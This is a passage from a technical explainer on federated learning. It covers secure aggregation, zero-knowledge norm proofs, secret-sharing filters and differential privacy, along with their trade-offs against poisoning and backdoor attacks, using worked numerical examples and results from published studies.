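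$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

"Mod $R$" means that numbers wrap around at $R$, as hours do on a clock. Clients first scale and round their updates to whole numbers.

Suppose three clients, A, B and C, have one-parameter updates of 5, 8 and 2, and numbers wrap around at 100. A and B share the mask 37, A and C share 64, and B and C share 81.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
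|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 37 + 64 | 106, which wraps to 6 |
| B | 8 | − 37 + 81 | 52 |
| C | 2 | − 64 − 81 | −143, which wraps to 57 |

The messages add up to 115, which wraps to 15, the sum of the three updates. Each message on its own is a random number, so the server learns nothing from it.

Phones often lose their connection, which leaves masks uncancelled. If B disappears before sending its message, the server has 6 + 57 = 63, although A and C's updates add up to 7. To correct the total, the server needs B's masks. Removing them gives 63 − 37 + 81 = 107, which wraps to 7. Clients therefore give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, so that enough remaining clients can rebuild a missing client's secrets.

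This repair exposes B's private update if B's message of 52 was only late, because the server now holds both of B's masks and can calculate 52 + 37 − 81 = 8. Each client therefore also adds a private mask. The other clients will help the server remove either a client's shared masks or its private mask, but never both.

The masks don't make messages much longer, because each pair of clients agrees on a short seed and expands it into a full-length mask. With the complete protocol from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), 1,024 clients with about a million parameters each sent 1.73 times as much data as they would have without protection. Missing clients create more work. With 500 clients and 100,000 parameters, the server needed 2 seconds when everyone finished, 62 seconds when 10 per cent dropped out and 143 seconds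 when 30 per cent did, because it had to regenerate every mask that a missing client shared with a remaining one. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this step as the main obstacle to using more clients. In SecAgg+, a later version of the protocol, each client shares masks with only a few others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduces the server's overhead from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$ for $N$ clients.

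### Why the server can no longer inspect

Malicious clients get the same protection as honest ones. If C doubles its update from 2 to 4, it sends 59 instead of 57 and the total becomes 17, which is no less plausible than 15. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their protocol doesn't verify inputs, and gave doubling as an example of a change that would be hard to detect. If the total was obviously wrong, the server could repeat the round with different clients. They considered having clients prove that their inputs were within range, but estimated that one such proof would take more resources than the whole protocol.

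Secure aggregation hides information that nearly every defence described earlier needs. Norm clipping needs the length of each update, Krum and FLAME need the distances between updates, DeepSight needs the output layer of each update, and FLDetector needs each client's past updates. The geometric median can still run under secure aggregation, but each client must apply its own weight, and the server can't check that the weight is correct.

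Bagdasaryan and colleagues cited this conflict in arguing that federated learning is open to backdoors. They wrote that secure aggregation "provably prevents anyone from auditing participants' data or updates", and that reading the updates would defeat the purpose of keeping data private. They allowed that future systems might detect anomalies without exposing any participant, which the protocols below attempt. *BaFFLe* (2020) assumes that the server can't stop poisoned updates under secure aggregation, so it looks for signs of a backdoor in the combined model.

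### Proving that an update is short

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A client can use one to show that its update is no longer than a bound $B$. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, built this into secure aggregation:

1. The server announces the bound, and honest clients shorten their updates to fit.
2. Each client sends a commitment to every parameter of its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides the number but prevents the client from changing it later.
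3. The client attaches a proof that the committed numbers respect the bound.
4. The server checks the proofs and discards any client whose proof fails.
5. The server combines the remaining commitments and opens only the total.

The last step works because multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them. If $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is the client's mask, the main part of a commitment to $w$ is $g^w h^r$, and

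$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2} = g^{w_1+w_2}\,h^{r_1+r_2}$$

The server obtains the sum of the masks and removes it to recover the sum of the updates. A second part of each commitment lets the server check that the masks add up correctly. Without that check, a client could pass the norm test and then corrupt the total by misreporting its masks.

To bound the norm, the client proves that the squares of its parameters add up to less than $B^2$. It must also prove that each parameter is small, because the square of a large number can wrap around to a small one. For example, if arithmetic wrapped at 101, a client could send 45, whose square, 2,025, wraps to 5.

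The server sees the total and whether each client passed the check. It may also see the length of each update, since Lycklama and colleagues suggest setting the bound at 1.5 times the median of the lengths clients report. It doesn't need to verify those reports as long as most clients are honest, because a minority can't move the median far. Privacy holds even if the server is malicious and colludes with a limited share of clients, but the check on clients is only guaranteed to work if the server follows the protocol.

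A proof that an update's norm is within a bound misses the same attacks as ordinary clipping, because it doesn't show the update's direction. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, the bound stopped a single client from planting a backdoor in one round by enlarging its update. When one client attacked in every round, the backdoor's success rate stayed below 10 per cent for common images. For rare images, it reached 50 per cent after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and 500 rounds on small photographs. Lycklama and colleagues consider an attack in every round unlikely, because the server picks phones at random and an attacker would need hundreds of thousands of them. Their argument doesn't apply to a small consortium of hospitals, where each hospital takes part in every round.

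The proofs also require a lot of computing resources. The table shows the requirements for 48 clients training an image classifier with 273,000 parameters. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the times for the two complete proofs.

| Check | Seconds per round | Data sent, relative to secure aggregation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (secure aggregation only) | 21 | 1 | 86 |
| Norm of the update | 2,250 | 36 | 85 |
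| Norm of a compressed update | 208 | 5 | 82 |
| Size of every parameter | 2,216 | 24 | 85 |
| Size of a random sample of parameters | 131 | 24 | 85 |

The complete proofs support the 2017 estimate that checking would take more resources than the aggregation itself. The overhead looks smaller when training is slow. For example, checking a sample raised the time per round from 881 to 1,114 seconds for a text model with 818,000 parameters.

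Sampling works because the server chooses which parameters to check after the clients have committed to them. If an attack must break the limit in at least 0.5 per cent of parameters, as Lycklama and colleagues assume, about 3,700 checks reduce the chance of missing it to one in 100 million, since $0.995^{3700} \approx 10^{-8}$. But a client that broke the limit in only one of the 273,000 parameters would escape detection almost 99 per cent of the time. Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to be useful. Sampling isn't safe for the norm check, because a single unchecked parameter could make the sum of squares wrap around.

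In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) report under 80 seconds of computation per client for updates with 250,000 parameters. RoFL took 157 seconds on a strong machine and 514 seconds on a weaker one for a norm proof on 262,000 parameters. The comparison with ACORN is rough because the hardware differed.

### Clients that check one another

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the clients do the checking, using Shamir secret sharing, which hides a number as the value of a random curve at $x = 0$. To hide 5 with a straight line, for example, a client might choose $5 + 3x$ and give three other clients its values at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them could work out the line and recover the 5, but one alone couldn't. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single value reveals nothing about the hidden number.

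Each client splits its update this way, along with a proof that the update passes the server's test. The other clients check their pieces of the proof and publish short summaries, which the server uses to determine whether the update passed. Each client then adds up its pieces of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs only the total. The curves have enough redundancy for the server to correct false summaries if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious, or up to 32 out of 100.

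The server can impose any test on a single update if it can write the test as additions and multiplications with public settings. This is more flexible than a norm bound, but it doesn't cover Krum or FLAME, which compare private updates with one another. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the settings with a small clean dataset, but the defence then no longer relies on updates alone.

They also assume that every honest client passes, and write that a client that doesn't has no incentive to take part in the round. The referral centre could meet a norm limit by scaling down its update, but it might have no honest way to pass a test of direction. Because nobody could read its update, nobody could tell whether the test had excluded a specialist or an attacker.

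With 100 clients, 10 per cent of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a digit classifier that was as accurate as one trained without poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per round. But its performance tests used updates of 1,000 numbers by default, and computation and communication grow in proportion to the length of the update. Each client sends every other client a piece of its update that is as long as the update itself. At EIFFeL's 56 bits per number, each of 100 clients training McMahan and colleagues' digit-reading network would send about 1.15 gigabytes per round for the updates alone. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduce both computation and communication by projecting updates onto fewer dimensions.

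### Computing distances on secret shares

Clients can also use their pieces to calculate how far apart two hidden updates are. Suppose a second client hides its update of 4 with the line $4 + x$, which gives pieces of 5, 6 and 7. Each of the three helpers subtracts this piece from the first client's and squares the result:

| Helper | Piece of 5 | Piece of 4 | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
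| 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 49 |

The squares lie on the curve $(1 + 2x)^2$. This curve has a higher degree than the original line, so the server needs three pieces instead of two to find its starting point: $3 \times 9 - 3 \times 25 + 49 = 1$. The result is the squared distance between 5 and 4, and the helpers calculated it without seeing either number.

BREA, which So, Güler and Avestimehr proposed in 2020, lets the server learn the distance between every pair of updates without reading the updates themselves. The server runs Multi-Krum on these distances and tells the clients which updates to include. The clients add up their pieces of those updates, and the server reconstructs the sum. Attacks that evade Krum still work, because the server chooses updates using the same distances it would use if it could read them. Krum also still tends to reject unusual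 honest clients.

The distances themselves reveal information. The server can see which hospital is unlike the others, though not in what way. It could learn more by colluding with two clients. If one submits an update of zero and the other submits a chosen vector $p$, the server can calculate, for every honest update $\Delta$,

$$\Delta \cdot p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\Delta\|^2 + \|p\|^2 - \|\Delta - p\|^2\right)$$

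because it has all three terms on the right. If $p$ is the gradient that a particular patient's record would produce, this is enough to run the similarity test for membership described earlier on each hospital separately. A protocol can therefore keep every update secret and still let the server ask a precise question about it.

Bonawitz and colleagues rejected splitting whole updates into pieces and sharing them between phones, because each piece is as long as the update. At four bytes per number, a client with the digit-reading network would send a total of about 660 megabytes to 99 others. Twenty hospitals could manage this more easily, since each would send about 126 megabytes.

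Other designs avoid comparing every pair of updates. RFLPA (2024) packs several numbers into each piece to reduce the data sent, and compares updates with one that the server trains on its own clean data. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) also relies on clean data. The server publishes a reference model, and each client proves in zero knowledge that its own model is close to the reference in distance and direction. An attacker can download the reference model and stay just within the limits.

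### Splitting updates between two servers

If two servers can be trusted not to collude, clients don't have to do the checking. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. For example, if numbers wrap around at 101, a client might split 7 into 58 and 50. Neither server can recover the 7 on its own, but each can add up the parts it receives, and adding the two totals gives the sum of all the updates.

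A filter such as FLAME also needs multiplication, since cosine similarity is built from products. To multiply hidden numbers $x$ and $y$, the servers use random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$, which they hold in split form. They reveal $x - a$ and $y - b$ to each other, which are random too, and use

$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b)$$

to obtain a split version of the product. Nguyen and colleagues designed an encrypted version of FLAME along these lines. In principle the servers can carry out the clustering, clipping and averaging on split values and open only the result, although some designs reveal intermediate results to save time.

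The filter works on the same numbers as it would without encryption, so it stops the same attacks and misses the same ones, including attacks by a majority of clients and backdoors that stay close to honest updates. The choice is between doing the extra computing and losing a defence that needs individual updates. For 20 clients with the digit-reading network, comparing all 190 pairs of updates takes about 316 million hidden multiplications per round, while checking only the 20 norms takes about 33 million.

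Simpler checks are therefore more common. In *SCIF*, Su, Bangalore and colleagues describe ELSA and the older Prio as systems that check whether each hidden input is within a permitted range. They warn that if a server is malicious, these systems mainly protect privacy and don't guarantee that the inputs are valid. Clients have little work to do. Bonawitz and colleagues note that a phone using Prio doesn't have to exchange messages back and forth, and that the servers' computation is also small.

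Finding a second server is harder. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call the two-server arrangement unrealistic for a company such as Meta, because an independent organisation would have to do as much computing as Meta despite having no stake in the model. People in the industry told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations had struggled to set it up, even with an outside non-profit. A hospital consortium may find it easier, since two of its members could run the servers and both would want the model. Those two would also have to resist pooling their information about the other members.

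### Looking at sums over small groups

The server can avoid most of the cryptography by running ordinary secure aggregation on small groups. *SAFELearning* (2021) assigns clients to random subgroups and discloses only part of each subgroup's combined model, so the server can look for anomalies while the rest stays private. This resembles bucketing, except that the server never sees the individual updates in each bucket. The examples below are simpler and let the server see the whole sum for each group.

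Suppose 100 clients form ten groups of ten and one client is malicious. If the server detects the bad sum and excludes that group, it also discards the updates of nine honest clients. Several attackers are usually spread across different groups, so the server discards many more honest updates. The table assumes that the server detects every group that contains an attacker.

| Group size | Honest clients discarded, 1 attacker | Honest clients discarded on average, 5 attackers | Attacker's visibility, relative to individual inspection |
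|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 71% |
| 5 | 4 | 18 | 45% |
| 10 | 9 | 37 | 32% |
| 20 | 19 | 63 | 22% |

That assumption is too favorable to large groups, as the last column shows. Averaging over $g$ clients divides the attacker's deviation by $g$ but divides the random variation among honest clients only by $\sqrt{g}$, so the attacker stands out less by a factor of $\sqrt{g}$. Small groups are better for detection by every measure, but they give each client less privacy because its update is combined with fewer others. In a group of two, if the server shares the sum, either client can subtract its own update to recover the other's.

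Reshuffling the groups each round helps the server find a persistent attacker. In groups of ten, each honest client shares the attacker's group with probability 9/99, or one in eleven. After three rounds, the expected number of honest clients that were in the attacker's group every time is $99/11^3$, or about 0.07, so the attacker is usually the only client whose group was suspicious in all three rounds. But the server would single out the referral centre in the same way, and would learn that the centre has unusual data without seeing its update.

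The server must also never receive overlapping sums of the same updates. In the three-client example, the pairs add up to 13 for A and B, 10 for B and C, and 7 for A and C. The server could calculate A's update as (13 + 7 − 10)/2 = 5. Reshuffling the groups between rounds is safer because the updates change, but some of a client's characteristics, such as the share of its records with a certain diagnosis, stay about the same. With enough rounds, the server could estimate these characteristics from the different groups' sums.

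### What recent protocols check

*Armadillo* continues the work on norm proofs. It lets the server check the overall norm and the largest parameter of each update, and ensures that the server always obtains the sum of the valid updates. A protocol that can only detect a bad input may have to abandon the round, which would let one malicious client stop training altogether. The robust version of ACORN offered similar guarantees, but its number of communication rounds grew with the logarithm of the number of clients, while Armadillo's is constant. Armadillo's checks do not cover an update's direction, so a small update that carries a backdoor would pass.

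Google has used secure aggregation on a large scale. Daly and colleagues name Willow, from 2025, as the successor to the original protocol, which Google used in its earlier system for phones. Willow lets each client send a single message and leave, while a small committee helps decrypt the total. Both protocols protect clients from the server, but that is not evidence that the server could check what the clients sent. A company choosing a protocol should ask about privacy and checking separately.

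### What the sum still reveals

Even when the protocol works perfectly, the server receives the sum, which can contain private information. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged this with the example of a phone keyboard, where the changed parameters show that at least one person in the group typed a certain word, but not who. That may be enough to reveal private information if the word is the name of a small village or a confidential project. The client described earlier that recovered other people's sentences also did so from an average.

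The sum also supports membership inference. In the earlier example, an update that averaged 400 perpendicular gradients had a similarity of 0.05 with each of them. If 100 clients contribute 400 examples each, the similarity falls to $1/\sqrt{40{,}000} = 0.005$. For the digit-reading network, with 1,663,370 parameters, unrelated random directions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{1{,}663{,}370} \approx 0.0008$. The gradient of a record used in training would therefore still have about six times the similarity of an unrelated direction, or about twenty times if each sum covered only ten clients.

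The attack would be harder in practice than this calculation suggests, because real gradients share common directions, which makes chance similarities larger, and several steps of local training would blur the signal. But the calculation shows why adding up 100 updates doesn't necessarily hide one record. The server would learn that some client held the record, though not which one, and that can be enough to disclose a diagnosis.

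A malicious server could also isolate part of one hospital's gradient by sending that hospital the real model and the others a model whose early units never activate. The others' gradients for those early layers would be zero, so the sum for those layers would be the one hospital's own gradient. Clients can prevent this by comparing fingerprints of the model before they train. The server might also fake all the other clients in a group, which is why Bonawitz and colleagues require registered identities when the server may be malicious.

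Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that system designers usually combine secure aggregation with differential privacy because earlier research found that secure aggregation alone does not protect sufficiently against membership inference.

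## Clipping and noise as protection and as cover

The clipping and noise that provide differential privacy limit how much any one record or client can affect the result. This limit applies to malicious clients too, so it restricts poisoning. But if clients add the noise themselves, the server has more trouble telling malicious updates from honest ones, because both are noisy.

### The definition, and whom it protects

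Call two datasets adjacent if they differ in one record, or in everything that one client holds. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for all adjacent datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The outcome is whatever an observer sees, such as the finished model. The additive term $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases in which the factor $e^\varepsilon$ doesn't hold. An earlier section also used $\delta$ for the share of malicious clients, which is unrelated. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 10 per cent without a particular patient's record. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, including the record can raise that to at most 11.1 per cent.

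Record-level privacy protects a single scan, while client-level privacy protects all of a hospital's scans. The same $\varepsilon$ means different things in the two cases, because extending a record-level guarantee to a hospital's 1,000 scans multiplies $\varepsilon$ by 1,000. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro found that record-level noise did not stop property inference, because the property belonged to the client's whole dataset.

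The amount of noise in the average also depends on who adds it. If clients trust the server, they send ordinary updates. The server clips each one to a length of at most $M$ and adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma M$ to every parameter of the sum, so the average of $K$ updates contains noise of $\sigma M/K$. If clients don't trust the server, each has to add noise to its own update before sending it. Protecting the whole update equally well takes noise of $\sigma M$ per client, which leaves $\sigma M/\sqrt{K}$ in the average. With 100 clients, that is ten times as much noise as when the server adds it.

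### How privacy limits poisoning

Suppose $k$ clients replace their honest data with something harmful. We can make the change one client at a time, and each step multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, plus the additive term. Altogether,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

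If $\delta$ is zero, $k$ clients can change the probability by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly when every client is honest, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. One malicious client can raise that chance to at most 1.6 per cent, and two can raise it to at most 2.7 per cent. With ten, the factor is 148, so the upper bound is 148 per cent and no longer limits the chance of failure.

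The limit covers every possible attack, including those not yet invented, and the server doesn't have to identify the attackers. But it depends on the number of attackers, not their share of the clients. A hundred compromised phones are only 0.01 per cent of a million, yet $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.046 for the formula to put any limit on that 1 per cent risk.

The guarantee also requires the server to clip and add noise correctly. Malicious clients can't avoid the server's clipping, but they can skip noise that they are supposed to add themselves.

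Client-level privacy limits an honest specialist's influence on the model as much as an attacker's. Suppose the other nineteen hospitals alone would produce a model with a 5 per cent chance of recognising the rare disease reliably. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, adding the referral centre can raise that chance to at most 8.2 per cent, however many patients it has. Record-level privacy avoids this problem because it limits the influence of each record, and the centre contributes many records.

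Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used the limit to certify individual predictions. (They are a different team from the one behind FedREDefense.) Let $F_A$ be the average probability that the model gives to its preferred class, taken over the randomness of training, and $F_B$ the average for the runner-up. At worst, $k$ malicious clients divide $F_A$ by $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply $F_B$ by the same factor. With $\delta = 0$, the prediction therefore can't change as long as

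$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \ln \frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

If the averages $F_A$ and $F_B$ are 0.9 and 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.2, so the prediction is safe from two attackers. More privacy (a smaller $\varepsilon$) raises the right-hand side only while $F_A$ stays well above $F_B$, because the added noise also brings the two averages closer together.

One test used the simple task of distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s, with 200 clients that held similar data. The best setting was $\varepsilon \approx 0.63$, which kept accuracy at 97 per cent and certified some predictions against about four malicious clients. At the test's $\delta = 0.0029$, the full formula allows no more than four attackers even if the model assigns every answer full confidence. The number of malicious clients covered was lower when the clients' data differed more.

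These certificates also greatly weaken privacy. Xie and colleagues estimated the averages by training 1,000 models, which multiplies the privacy budget by 1,000, to about 630, under the basic accounting rule they cite. A predictor built this way would resist a few attackers but would no longer be private in any useful sense.

### Tests against backdoors

Researchers tried noise as a defence well before they had these certificates. Sun and colleagues added a little noise after clipping and called the result "weak" differential privacy, because they chose the amount to stop attacks, not to protect data. Noise that seems adequate for one round can also give a very weak privacy guarantee over hundreds of rounds, since each round reveals a little more about the clients' data.

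Naseri and colleagues compared this defence with noise that does have a stated guarantee. They used handwritten characters from 2,400 clients, with 24 clients per round and an attacker in every round. Noise added by the server protects clients, while noise added by clients protects individual records, so equal values of $\varepsilon$ in the table don't mean equal privacy.

| Protection | Backdoor success (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
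|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 92 |
| Clipping at 5 | 37 | about 90 |
| Clipping at 5 and a little noise | 16 | about 90 |
| Clipping at 3 | 7 | about 90 |
| Server noise, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 38 | 83 |
| Server noise, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 6 | 78 |
| Client noise, $\varepsilon = 7.5$ | 47 | 82 |
| Client noise, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 10 | 62 |

(For the last setting, the paper also gives an accuracy of 69 per cent.)

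In Naseri and colleagues' tests on this dataset, clipping at 3 did about as well against backdoors as the stronger server noise and left the model 12 points more accurate. These figures don't really support their conclusion that differential privacy stops backdoors better than clipping or weak noise, with only a limited loss of accuracy. The better argument for noise is that it also protects privacy. In a separate test on purchase records, it reduced the accuracy of a membership inference attack from 68 per cent to about 55, compared with 50 for guessing.

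The effect of client noise depended on whether attackers added it too. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, the backdoor's success rate fell from 97 to 35 per cent when everybody added noise. When only honest clients did, the backdoor worked better than with no noise, presumably because the noise blurred the honest updates that would have counteracted the backdoor.

Other early tests were less favourable. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that client-level privacy weakened their backdoor only at settings that also damaged the model's performance on its main task. Backdoors on rare inputs were especially persistent. *Attack of the Tails* reports that attackers who kept their updates short enough got past both clipping and weak noise. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), a backdoor tied to rare words still worked about 75 per cent of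 the time when the noise noticeably interfered with ordinary use.

### How noise hides attackers

Suppose two malicious clients send identical updates of length 1, with a million parameters each. Their cosine similarity is 1, which is easy to spot. Every client then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each parameter, which is roughly the amount needed to protect a whole update of that length. The noise in each update has a length of about 1,000, so the similarity of the two malicious updates falls to about one millionth. Unrelated noise vectors have chance similarities of around one thousandth, so the server cannot detect the pair. The model can still learn because noise partly averages out over many clients and rounds, but the filter has to work on each client's update individually.

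Record-level protection needs less noise, but that noise can still be enough to defeat a filter. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and 30 clients per round, six of them malicious. The table shows the results when the malicious clients left out the noise and when they added it like the other clients.

| Filter | Malicious clients add noise? | Malicious updates kept (%) | Honest updates kept (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
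|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |
| DeepSight | No | 4 | 100 | 13.3 |
| FLAME | No | 2 | 66 | 12.8 |
| None | Yes | 100 | 100 | 77.3 |
| DeepSight | Yes | 100 | 100 | 83.5 |
| FLAME | Yes | 41 | 56 | 65.2 |

The noise weakened the backdoor, as the earlier studies would predict. It also removed most of the benefit of filtering, so DeepSight with noise protected the model far less than DeepSight did against attackers who skipped the noise. Filtering lost its benefit because the noise brought the similarities of all pairs of updates close to zero, while without noise, pairs of malicious updates were much more alike than other pairs.

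Attackers can also exploit the noise on purpose. Li and colleagues designed a coordinated attack that succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time on average, across four datasets and the six defences. Attackers who added ordinary noise averaged 57.5 per cent, and those who added none averaged 51.9. The 90.3 per cent average somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because models trained on one of the datasets, which labelled tweets as positive or negative, were easy to mislead: they were only about 60 per cent accurate even on ordinary tweets.

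Less noise gave the coordinated attackers less cover. On digits with $\varepsilon = 10$, Krum, FLAME and a filter called FreqFed held the attack's success rate to between 11 and 14 per cent, but at $\varepsilon = 5$, which requires more noise, the attack succeeded almost every time against all three. A consortium that relies on one of these filters would therefore have to give its patients weaker privacy to keep the filter working. Adding enough extra noise at the server to cut the attack's success rate from 99.9 to 42.5 per cent also cut the model's accuracy from 88.2 to 11.2 per cent, about the same as guessing.

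### The cost of having both

These are results for particular filters, and a better filter might do better. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, asked what the best possible one could achieve if the server is honest-but-curious. Clients must then protect their records from the server itself, so everything a client sends during training has to satisfy differential privacy. For any such method, the expected excess loss on honest clients' data is at least of the order of

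$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 K m^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{K}\,\zeta^2$$

The symbols, adapted to the notation used so far, are:

- $d$, the number of parameters;
- $K$, the number of clients, of which up to $f$ (fewer than half) are malicious;
- $m$, the number of records each client holds;
- $\varepsilon$, the record-level privacy budget;
- $\zeta^2$, the limit on how much honest clients' gradients differ, as in the heterogeneity bound given earlier.

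The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Allouah and colleagues proved it for a simple task, in which the "model" is the average of the clients' data vectors. Methods meant to train any model must also handle this task, so if it is hard, they face the same difficulty.

Suppose each record is a vector of length about 1. Changing one record moves a client's average by about $1/m$, so the client needs noise of about $1/(\varepsilon m)$ in every direction to hide the change. Over $d$ parameters, the squared length of the noise is $d/(\varepsilon^2 m^2)$. Averaging over $K$ clients divides this by $K$, so privacy adds a squared error of $d/(\varepsilon^2 K m^2)$ when every client is honest.

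The noise also makes honest updates differ, and attackers can hide in that variation just as they can in real differences between clients' data. The unavoidable error from real differences is $(f/K)\,\zeta^2$. Replacing $\zeta^2$ with the variance of the noise in one direction, $1/(\varepsilon^2 m^2)$, gives the middle term of the formula. This term is the extra error from requiring both privacy and robustness, and it disappears if there are no attackers or no noise.

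Dividing the privacy cost by this interaction cost gives

$$\frac{d/(\varepsilon^2 K m^2)}{f/(\varepsilon^2 K m^2)} = \frac{d}{f}$$

For example, a system might have 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, with 100,000 records per client, a model with 10,000 parameters, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The privacy term is then 0.0004 and the interaction term is 0.0000002, which is 2,000 times smaller. With McMahan and colleagues' digit-reading network, the interaction term would be over 300,000 times smaller than the privacy term.

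When a model has more parameters than there are attackers, which is nearly always, the interaction adds little to the error that privacy already causes. An ordinary filter may still fail on noisy updates, because the ratio compares the smallest errors that any method could achieve. The known guarantees for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians are worse by a factor of $d$ in the interaction part, which makes the error from the interaction $f$ times the error from privacy. The ratio also doesn't show whether the error from privacy is itself acceptable, and the bound concerns average loss, so it gives no assurance about backdoors on rare inputs.

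SMEA, a rule from Allouah and colleagues, comes within a logarithmic factor of the bound for losses with a single well-defined minimum. It considers every possible group of $K - f$ clients, measures how much each group's updates vary in the direction where they vary most, and averages the updates of the group with the smallest such variation. There are 53,130 groups to check with 25 clients and 5 attackers, and about 17 trillion with 100 clients and 10 attackers. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) acknowledge in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* that SMEA was tested with at most seven clients and a model with 69 parameters.

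The formula's $m^2$ benefit disappears if clients want to hide their whole datasets and not just single records, because replacing an entire dataset can move a client's average by about 1 instead of $1/m$. With 100,000 records per client, both noise terms would be ten billion times larger at the same $\varepsilon$.

Researchers are still working out the client-level case, in which the privacy guarantee covers a whole client throughout training. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that most earlier work protected single records or single training steps, and studies the open question of how small the error can be under the client-level guarantee. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) studies how well models trained with client noise perform on new data. It finds an unavoidable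 conflict between privacy and robustness, although performance on new data doesn't always get steadily worse as privacy increases. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) combines clipping, momentum and robust aggregation in an algorithm meant to need fewer of the strong assumptions that proofs in this area usually require.

### When clients trust the server

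The conflict largely comes from whether noise is added before or after filtering. If clients add the noise, the server has to filter noisy updates. A trusted server can instead filter the updates before adding noise itself.

Robustness reduces the noise needed for privacy. In the earlier example, four honest clients sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. Whatever a fifth client sends, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1, so a small amount of noise would hide that client's effect on the result. The mean could move by any amount, so no finite amount of noise would hide the client's effect. A real system would also have to check, without revealing anything private, that the other values are close together, since the median can move much further when they aren't. Privacy also supports robustness, because of the $e^{k\varepsilon}$ limit. Allouah and colleagues cite results from 2022 showing that the two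 goals help each other when the server doesn't try to learn clients' private data.

Those results don't settle the matter for hospitals, which, like banks, often can't let a central server see unprotected updates. Allouah and colleagues studied a curious server for this reason. They also note that work on this kind of robust averaging typically assumes that honest inputs come from one distribution, which isn't true of the twenty hospitals.

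### CafCor

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, looked for something between noise from a trusted server and noise from every client. In their method, CafCor, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random seed before training. The seed generates noise that one of the two adds and the other subtracts, as with the masks in secure aggregation. If $g_i$ is client $i$'s clipped gradient, the noisy version is

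$$\tilde g_i = g_i + \bar v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} v_{ij}, \qquad v_{ij} = -v_{ji}$$

where $\bar v_i$ is independent noise and $v_{ij}$ is the noise that clients $i$ and $j$ share. Each client sends a running average of these noisy gradients. Unlike masks in secure aggregation, the noise leaves the server with something to inspect, and the independent part stays in the total to protect what the sum reveals.

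Suppose there are 100 clients and every piece of noise has variance $s^2$ in each parameter. Each client adds 99 shared pieces and one independent piece to its gradient, for a total noise variance of $100s^2$. If everyone is honest, the shared pieces cancel in the average, leaving a variance of $s^2/100$. If each client instead added only independent noise with variance $100s^2$, the average would have a noise variance of $s^2$, which is 100 times as much.

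Malicious clients can stop some of the noise from cancelling, because they don't have to add their half of it. If 10 of the 100 clients are malicious and the server excludes them all, each honest client's update is left with ten uncancelled pieces of noise and its independent piece. The noise variance in the average of the 90 honest clients' updates is then $11s^2/90$, or about $0.12s^2$.

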